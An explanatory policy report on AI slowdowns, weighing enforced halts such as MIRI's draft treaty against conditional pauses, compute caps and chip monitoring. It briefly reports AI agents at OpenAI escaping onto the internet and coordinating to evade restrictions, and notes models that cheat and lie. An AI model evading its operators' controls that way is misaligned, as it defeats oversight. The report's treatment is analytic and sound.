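# Designing AI slowdowns that avoid the dangers of enforcement

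## What slowing AI involves and how enforcement can cause harm

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is any measure that makes AI capabilities advance later than they otherwise would, up to a full stop. Most people who call for one fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them, and they want more time for safety research, laws and institutions. But several rich companies and at least two great powers want the technology badly. Making unwilling actors comply may take inspectors, embargoes or, at the extreme, air strikes, which can themselves do great damage. An *enforcement hazard* is a large-scale harm that comes from the effort to make actors comply with a slowdown.

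Proposals differ in how much of that hazard they involve. An *enforced halt* is a ban on training AI systems beyond a set limit, backed by inspections and by penalties that can include the use of force. This report covers four *softer measures*, which rely on little or no coercion: pauses that begin when a model shows a dangerous ability, limits that companies adopt voluntarily, limits built into chips, and regulation that tightens step by step.

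### What drives AI progress

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The processing power used to train or run models is called *compute*. It is measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. For example, a rule might forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. A model at or near the highest capability reached so far is called a *frontier model*.

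*Algorithmic progress* means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. It complicates a slowdown because someone can memorize a better training method and carry it across a border, which makes methods harder to control than chips, which are expensive and can be counted.

AI has recently begun to speed up its own development. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate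 of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says she thinks Anthropic has already met it.

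The worry behind these measurements is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a hypothetical AI system that does research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. That scenario assumes a fully autonomous loop, whereas METR measured people who were still doing the work with AI help.

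### What a slowdown can restrict

A *compute cap* is an upper limit, fixed or rising on a schedule, on the compute used for a training run or by a developer. The most familiar kind caps single training runs, which leaves most research unaffected. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* says that final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, based on one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes into experiments and similar work, where most algorithmic progress happens. The essay therefore favours a cap on all research compute, with a tax just below the cap and a limit on single runs as a backstop. This would affect the speed of progress more directly, but it is harder to enforce because a company could report its experiments as inference, the everyday running of finished models. A giant training run is harder to disguise.

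Governments can restrict the supply of chips, through export bans or a moratorium on new data centres, without knowing how anyone uses them. Because these restrictions don't distinguish between uses, they reduce the compute available for scientific tools such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold as well as for frontier training.

Restricting a model's release keeps it from the public, including most people who would misuse it, but the developer can still use it in-house to build the next one. This leaves a large gap once AI does much of the research. Some recent measures target internal use instead. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Any of these restrictions can be used for *pacing*, which means limiting how fast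 frontier capabilities advance without stopping the advance.

### Overhang

If a slowdown holds back training while chips and methods keep improving, the unused improvements, called the *overhang*, accumulate and allow a jump when the slowdown ends. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run. Each year, chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar and better methods halve the FLOP needed for a given result, so $1 billion buys four times as much effective training. Without a slowdown, effective training grows from 1 to 4 to 16 in two years, and the developer can study a model at each level. If a two-year pause instead holds every model at 1 while chips and methods improve at the same rate, the developer can train a model at 16 as soon as the pause ends. That is no later than it would have reached 16 without the pause, and nobody has had the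 chance to learn from a model at 4.

In practice the pause would slow progress on methods somewhat, because researchers could not try them at full scale. If methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2, the combined gain would be threefold a year and the jump would be to 9. At the normal pace the developer would then need about five more months to reach 16, so the two-year pause would have delayed it by about five months.

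The same arithmetic makes a pause harder to police the longer it lasts. After two years of undiminished progress, a model at the permitted ceiling costs about $63 million instead of $1 billion. Many more actors can then afford to exceed the ceiling, and each would gain more by doing so. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concludes that a slowdown should stretch across the period in which safety work is most productive, with capabilities still rising slowly, and that a short stop before that period may do harm. The size of the overhang is unclear, because a slowdown of several years would reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware progress, and an industry already short of chips has few idle ones to stockpile.

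### Degrees of coercion

A *conditional pause* is a commitment to stop if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a commitment or rule takes effect. A company can make this commitment alone. Companies can also limit themselves together through a mutual pledge, and could let an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company, check that they keep it. A *chip-level mechanism* is a feature of AI hardware or its firmware that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Step-by-step regulation works through licences and fines. The table lists the means of compliance from mildest to harshest.

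| Means of compliance | What an unwilling actor faces | Softer measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | Criticism at most | Conditional pause |
| Mutual pledge | The other parties may drop their own limits | Voluntary limits among companies |
| Technical limit | The chip reports or blocks the forbidden use | Chip-level mechanism |
| Fine or licence | A regulator takes money or the right to operate | Step-by-step regulation |
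| Trade denial | Suppliers may not sell it chips or the tools to make them | None |
| Sabotage | Rivals damage its project, secretly or openly | None |
| Military force | Rivals destroy its data centres | None |

The table shows where each form usually falls, but a particular design can end up with stronger enforcement. For example, a legislature could write a conditional pause into law. A limit built into a chip binds only buyers who cannot get chips without it, so someone has to control the supply, which is already a kind of trade denial. An enforced halt uses everything in the lower half of the table.

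### How enforcement goes wrong

War could start when one state suspects that a rival is training a forbidden or decisive system and fears that waiting will endanger its own security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how the conflict could escalate. The state first spies on the project, then uses insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage the training run. If that fails, it openly launches cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then fires missiles at the data centres. Finally, the states threaten each other's other assets and slide into wider hostilities. A short *breakout time*, the time a violator would need to reach a prohibited capability, leaves less time for diplomacy between these steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times may be very short, even on limited compute, once AI can automate AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang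 expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, much as nuclear deterrence did, and think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. Their forecast depends on how frightened governments behave. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS, separates their argument into three claims and gives reasons to believe and to doubt each one.

Surveillance tends to spread because inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller amounts of compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe checking a limit on training with inspectors who count chips, cameras that show whether any leave the building, and tracking along the supply chain. A cheating state could spread one run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If algorithmic progress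 cuts the compute needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, inspectors have to watch machines a tenth of the size. Eventually, as Scott Alexander notes in *Pause For Thought*, his survey of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, somebody can train one on a laptop. By then a government has the staff, legal powers and equipment to look into a great many computers, and it can find other uses for them after the slowdown has ended, though this last step is a guess about politics. The nearest thing to evidence in that debate came from Matthew Barnett, who pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria, such as bans on genetic engineering, that became permanent.

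Enforcing a slowdown concentrates power in whoever runs the regime, because they decide who may train what, grant exceptions, read the inspectors' reports and declare the slowdown over. These powers give them leverage over every company and state that depends on AI. Their leverage grows much stronger if they also let one approved project continue, because that project then has capabilities that nobody else may build, and no rival remains to check it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect other states to anticipate this and attack such a project before it succeeds, which would again lead to war. Whether a pause could end in outright tyranny is disputed. Alexander calls the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working.

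A crisis can also break out when nobody has cheated. A data centre that serves customers can look much like one that is training a forbidden model, and Scher and Thiergart think the two will likely be difficult to tell apart by outward signs such as power consumption when a capable state is hiding something. A rival's analysts therefore work from ambiguous signals and have good reason to assume the worst, while the accused state cannot easily prove its innocence without revealing commercial and military secrets. The accused state can make mistakes too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe that training runs often behave unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. That unpredictability could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary bug for an attack and retaliate. The three also propose that rivals tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that AI inspectors report only whether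 a site follows the rules.

### The design problem

The harm from enforcement and the harm from AI belong in one account. For any design:

total risk = AI risk that remains + hazard that enforcement adds

A good slowdown design lowers the combined risk from AI and from enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe without any slowdown is 10%. An enforced halt cuts it to 3% but adds a 5% chance of a comparable disaster through war or oppression, for a total of 8%. A softer measure cuts the AI risk only to 7% but adds just 0.5%, for a total of 7.5%, which is slightly better. If the halt added 4% instead of 5%, its total would be 7%, and it would be the safer option. Nobody can measure these risks to within a percentage point, which is a large part of why well-informed people disagree.

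Either term can also move in the opposite direction from the one expected. A softer measure may raise the AI risk if it leaves an overhang or holds back only the most careful developers. The enforcement term counts only the hazard that a design adds. If states would sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, as Hendrycks et al. predict, a treaty that calmed their suspicions could make that term negative.

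### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The best-known call for a slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The companies did not stop. Few people defended the plan as written, even among those who feared AI. *Pause For Thought* records that the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for a simple six-month pause, partly because most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. In 2025 the institute published a broader statement, which now has 134,015 signatures,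 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

By December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were talking about restraint. In June, Anthropic said that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that AI development needs to slow, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin doubted that much would follow because the companies have competing incentives.

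On 6 December Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone. According to The Express Tribune, he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but thought it worth trying for, since it could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls that also constrain China, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish figures on their own speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, tracks how much its staff use AI agents and how many experiments they run. But Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two companies agree on neither the unit of measurement nor the threshold at which to slow down.

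## The case for an enforced halt

Several organisations that campaign on AI risk think voluntary restraint by companies will achieve little, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the control of advanced AI since the early 2000s, the advocacy group ControlAI, and PauseAI, a grassroots protest movement. All three want governments to impose a binding ban on anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. PauseAI, for example, asks for a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. These groups believe softer measures lose most of a pause's benefit because they leave someone free to continue.

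### Why softer measures would fail

Advocates of an enforced halt argue first that making superintelligence safe may take decades. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can predict what it will do in a new situation by inspecting its billions of internal numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, that companies cannot yet reliably stop users from tricking models into forbidden answers, or stop the models from cheating and lying. They expect harder problems to appear only in systems strong enough to do irreversible damage. They do not claim to know how long the work will take, and would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can cut short. But they concede that a pause of around five years "might reduce risk substantially".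 If so, a softer measure that delayed development by five years would be quite valuable even by MIRI's reasoning.

One objection is that AI systems could do the safety research themselves and shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous. They accept that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble. METR has since measured a speed-up at Anthropic that supports both sides. AI can evidently help with research, but the faster progress METR measured was in capabilities.

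On this view, a halt also has to cover everyone, because one misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would endanger people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These figures cover only the time needed to match today's most advanced systems, and getting from there to superintelligence could take much longer. Developers who were behind might also slow down once they had nobody ahead to copy. A partial pause could therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, though nobody knows by how much.

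Limits on release don't restrict how a company uses a model internally, where it can also do harm. In an incident that became public in July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Scher and colleagues write that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive inspections. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, developers who plan to stop at the first sign of danger may stop too late.

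Finally, the camp expects competition to weaken any voluntary limit. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, argues that superintelligence would give its owner an advantage no rival could overcome, so every developer is tempted to take a few more safety shortcuts than the others. Each shortcut looks sensible on its own, since it probably won't be the one that causes a disaster. The shortcuts stop only when even the least careful developer is too frightened to take another, and Amadori sees no reason to think this point is safe. Amadori works at ControlAI but presents these as personal views.

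ControlAI treats the companies' statements as evidence. News outlets reported Anthropic's June 2026 statement on pausing as a call for a global pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected that the company had only favoured giving the world "the option to slow or temporarily pause". OpenAI then published a similarly hedged essay. When CNN asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the industry should slow down, he began by saying that the company would keep building. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who also doubted that the call was genuine.

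ControlAI is right that wanting the option to pause is different from pausing. It also claims that the companies are deliberately vague to please both safety advocates and investors, which is harder to prove because it concerns motives. Finally, it accused Clark of sidestepping the danger of losing control, but a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* quotes more of the interview, in which Clark asked how people could keep control over "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before.

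### The three filters

Amadori proposes that any plan to survive superintelligence must prevent three dangers: all-out war between nuclear powers, a misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the AI. AI safety research addresses only the second. Amadori expects that even if this research succeeded completely, governments would seize the leading project before it was finished, and a superpower that saw itself losing would attack. Backing a trustworthy company also fails, because a government would take what it built. Racing to be first prevents none of the three dangers.

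Amadori goes further and argues that safety research makes matters worse while the race continues. Engineers can measure capabilities more easily than safety, so they apply each new method to capabilities faster. Amadori's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. It made models better behaved, but in Amadori's view it improved their capabilities a lot more.

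The test is useful against plans that solve one danger by ignoring the others. But its conclusions depend on superintelligence giving a decisive and permanent lead, and on governments realising this in time to fight over it. Amadori is very confident that a losing superpower would commit open acts of war, based on an argument about incentives. Amadori also does not put the alternative the paper favours, international coordination backed by monitoring and deterrence, through the same filters. An enforced halt could also start a war, and it would give great power to whoever ran it.

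### How MIRI's treaty would work

The United States and China would lead the treaty as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the detailed rules.

Under the central rule, member states would ban any single training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because people already hold copies of many such models.

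The cap is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Existing models could stay in service, and the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they cap compute because developers can measure it before training.

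To check the cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes a forbidden run on unmonitored chips impractically slow.

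Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether a facility was running old models or training new ones. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, and members would normally not sell them to countries outside the treaty.

The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, because of algorithmic progress, a given capability takes a third as much compute each year as the year before. At that pace, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, could match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Funding, teaching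 or publishing prohibited research would count as assisting it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Each country would punish violations by its own researchers. The United States and China would also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a small group trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Penalties could be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

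No government is ready to sign such a treaty, so an appendix sketches one way to reach it in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. Then they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test verification methods on each other, before the full treaty took effect. The remaining stages are to solve the safety and social problems and, eventually, to build superintelligence safely.

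Chips would also be registered by cluster size, starting with clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day. Scher and colleagues expect registering clusters of 100 to take about 100 days and clusters of 16 to take until the second year. That timeline fits poorly with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

### What happens to violators

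A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If that failed, the council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, and demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware. It could also call for sanctions. The draft also provides for harsher measures, which it calls Protective Actions. These include hacking an AI project, seizing its chips and destroying them by military force. Except in emergencies, countries would first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

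Countries that never joined would be subject to the same measures. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Others could still attack a later project. The treaty also presumes that unauthorised AI development in breach of the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a developer could not claim a harmless purpose as a defence.

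The procedure is weakest in a dispute between the two leading powers. Because the council needs consensus both to order an inspection and to find a violation, either power could block a case against itself. The other could still act alone on credible evidence, and the council would review its action afterwards. The formal procedure could therefore stall early, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence and eventually its own force.

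### How low a ceiling can inspectors enforce?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a training limit. These are MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column below applies MIRI's assumption about chip speed to each limit.

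| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban level in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 | About 32 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None given | About 320 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 32,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 32,000 |

The highest limits are a thousand times MIRI's. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, that gap equals about six years of progress. Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a computing cluster may run, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively, which slows any secret attempt to train a forbidden model.

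Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation can become before enforcement stops working. They call this size, measured in compute or an equivalent, the *enforcement breaking point*. An agreement has to stop declared sites from cheating, bring new chips under control, and find hidden chips. Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still do the other two jobs at low limits, because they can monitor each declared chip and very few companies make the essential parts.

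Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres become hard to detect below roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on the building. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner tries to hide it, inspectors cannot rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

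Satellite detection fails below a certain facility size, and how much training a site that small can do depends on how long it runs. On MIRI's assumptions, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would exceed the 10^24 limit in 12 days. It would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27, and even a site with 10,000 chips would need just over three. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a limit of 10^27, but that limit permits much stronger models. MIRI's lower limit leaves less AI risk but requires more intrusive searches, because enforcing it depends more on sales records, informers and police work. Those methods have gaps too, since Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

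### How the camp answers the charge of enforcement hazard

Supporters of a halt rely first on deterrence, since a government that believes it will lose its data centres has little reason to start a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues openly state the threat of force, which similar treaties often leave implicit, because they think clear incentives work better. If the threat is credible, countries should rarely have to carry it out. However, most of the draft's precedents for Protective Actions are cases in which threats had failed. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and continued its programme despite sanctions.

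Staged entry is meant to lower the chance of a false alarm. By the time the limits took effect, the two powers would have practised exchanging data and inspecting each other. Past arms control treaties offer some support for this. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites. But trust built this way can be lost. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

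Supporters of an enforced halt mainly argue that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies drastic precautions, given how strictly governments treat much smaller risks such as nuclear accidents. They accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. But without a treaty, they expect a company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. They say narrow legal powers and shared control would limit abuse of the treaty. Amadori makes a similar comparison about war, arguing that the race itself is likely to cause it. If so, enforcement adds less danger than it seems to. The comparison is weaker if superintelligence is far off or easier to make safe than MIRI thinks, because the treaty has no end date and its powers could outlast the need for them.

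Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Protective Actions, which can include military force, are drastic and escalatory. They keep them as a last resort, but accept that some may have to be pre-emptive and that countries could misuse them. The draft therefore forbids annexation and regime change, and requires an attacker to publish its aims and stop once the threat is gone. The attacker must spare civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

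Treaty members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but that promise doesn't bind countries outside the treaty, and a member that thinks it was wrongly accused may break it. Amadori sees no strong mechanism that would stop a fight over AI between nuclear powers from escalating. That warning applies equally to strikes that enforce a treaty and strikes meant to win a race.

### The Sanders bill

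A proposal for a ban backed by punishment reached the US Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he had introduced a different bill, S. 4214, to stop the construction of new data centres. FastDemocracy's *S 4214* (2026) lists that bill as referred to the Senate's commerce committee.

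According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere.

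The bill differs from MIRI's treaty in ways that matter to the argument for a halt. Its pause could end as soon as the agency had rules in place, while MIRI wants to wait until safety research has a record of success. The bill would bind only the United States until other countries agreed, and MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly, as systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably include models already on sale. MIRI's treaty defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

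Some current employees of AI companies, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have endorsed the bill. But Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

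## Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

MIRI's treaty would bind developers from the start, at a level that dozens of models have already passed. A conditional pause lets developers continue until a test shows that a model has a specified dangerous ability, and then stops them only if they lack the safeguards for it. Drafters of such a commitment must name the ability, the test for it, the safeguard required, and the work that stops if the safeguard isn't ready.

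### From the 2023 debate to a conditional treaty

*Aim for Conditional AI Pauses*, an essay from the 2023 debate on pausing AI, argued that campaigners should ask for a pause that depends on tests of what models can do, instead of a blanket ban on systems stronger than GPT-4. Its anonymous author, a researcher at a major AI company, also feared that public pressure for an immediate pause would lead companies to spend their effort on looking responsible.

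In September 2023, Anthropic published the first *responsible scaling policy*, a company's public rules for testing and securing its models as they grow more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

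Anthropic's promise to pause training was implicit and had exceptions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In the second version of the policy, it widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

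Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, had earlier described the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

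Under all these commitments, the company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a conditional treaty that would give that decision to public bodies. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would need some of the inspections that MIRI wants, but training could continue unless the institutes ordered a pause.

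### From trigger to release

The mildest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

In a hypothetical trial, a developer tests a new model for this ability by asking 60 science graduates to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous agent. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half have only the internet. The developer has already announced that the model crosses the threshold if its users get at least twice as many of the critical steps right as the internet group. The internet group gets 20% of them right and the model's users get 45%, so the commitment takes effect. The developer stops training anything larger and keeps the model off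 the market.

The developer now needs the safeguards. Anthropic's list for this threshold includes classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for weapons content), controls on which trusted users can bypass them, payments to outsiders who find ways round the defences, and security against theft. In the example, the developer has everything ready except a good classifier, because testers can still get past the current one by rewording their questions. The developer spends six weeks retraining the classifier, outside testers fail to break the new one, and the company releases the model and resumes training. The retraining changes only the safeguards and does not remove any information about weapons from the model.

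Anthropic faced a milder version of this decision in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. Because it had prepared them in advance, it didn't have to pause. Supporters of if-then commitments hope for this outcome, since a company that expects a costly stop has a reason to build the safeguards early.

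The threshold for automated research is much harder to handle. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If compute and methods each normally improve threefold a year, effective training grows ninefold a year, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. At that point Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals, and that nobody, including state-backed hackers and the company's own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing them. Nobody knows how to build that argument in six weeks. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), doubts that anyone will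 soon be able to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

### Why it should need less coercion

A company gives up almost nothing by accepting a conditional pause while the danger is absent. Even one that thinks the fears are exaggerated can sign, because it expects the condition never to be met. The parties can disagree about the risk when they sign, as long as they agree on what would count as evidence of it.

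A failed test should make it easier to get everyone's consent to a pause, because it is more concrete than a forecast, especially if regulators and rival companies can repeat it. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted governments or competitors to act.

A short pause also gives rivals less to gain from cheating and leaves less overhang. In the earlier overhang example, a three-month pause would allow a jump of about 1.4 times when it ended, compared with 16 times after a two-year pause.

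The weakness is that companies are most tempted to break the promise just when the condition is met, because a model that can do the work of a research department is worth far more to its owner than one that can't. Anthropic gave a version of this as a reason for rewriting its policy. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Companies are willing to sign because they give up little by doing so, and their signing therefore tells us little about whether they will stop. A conditional pause probably needs less coercion when the evidence is plain and the remedy quick, as in the weapons example, but for automated research it may only postpone the argument about coercion.

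### The case for a short, late pause

Supporters of a late pause think that a month of safety work is more useful when researchers have access to the dangerous system, or something close to it, because they can test their ideas on it and use capable AI assistants. During a pause in 2023, researchers would have been studying GPT-4, which lacked many of the abilities that worry people now.

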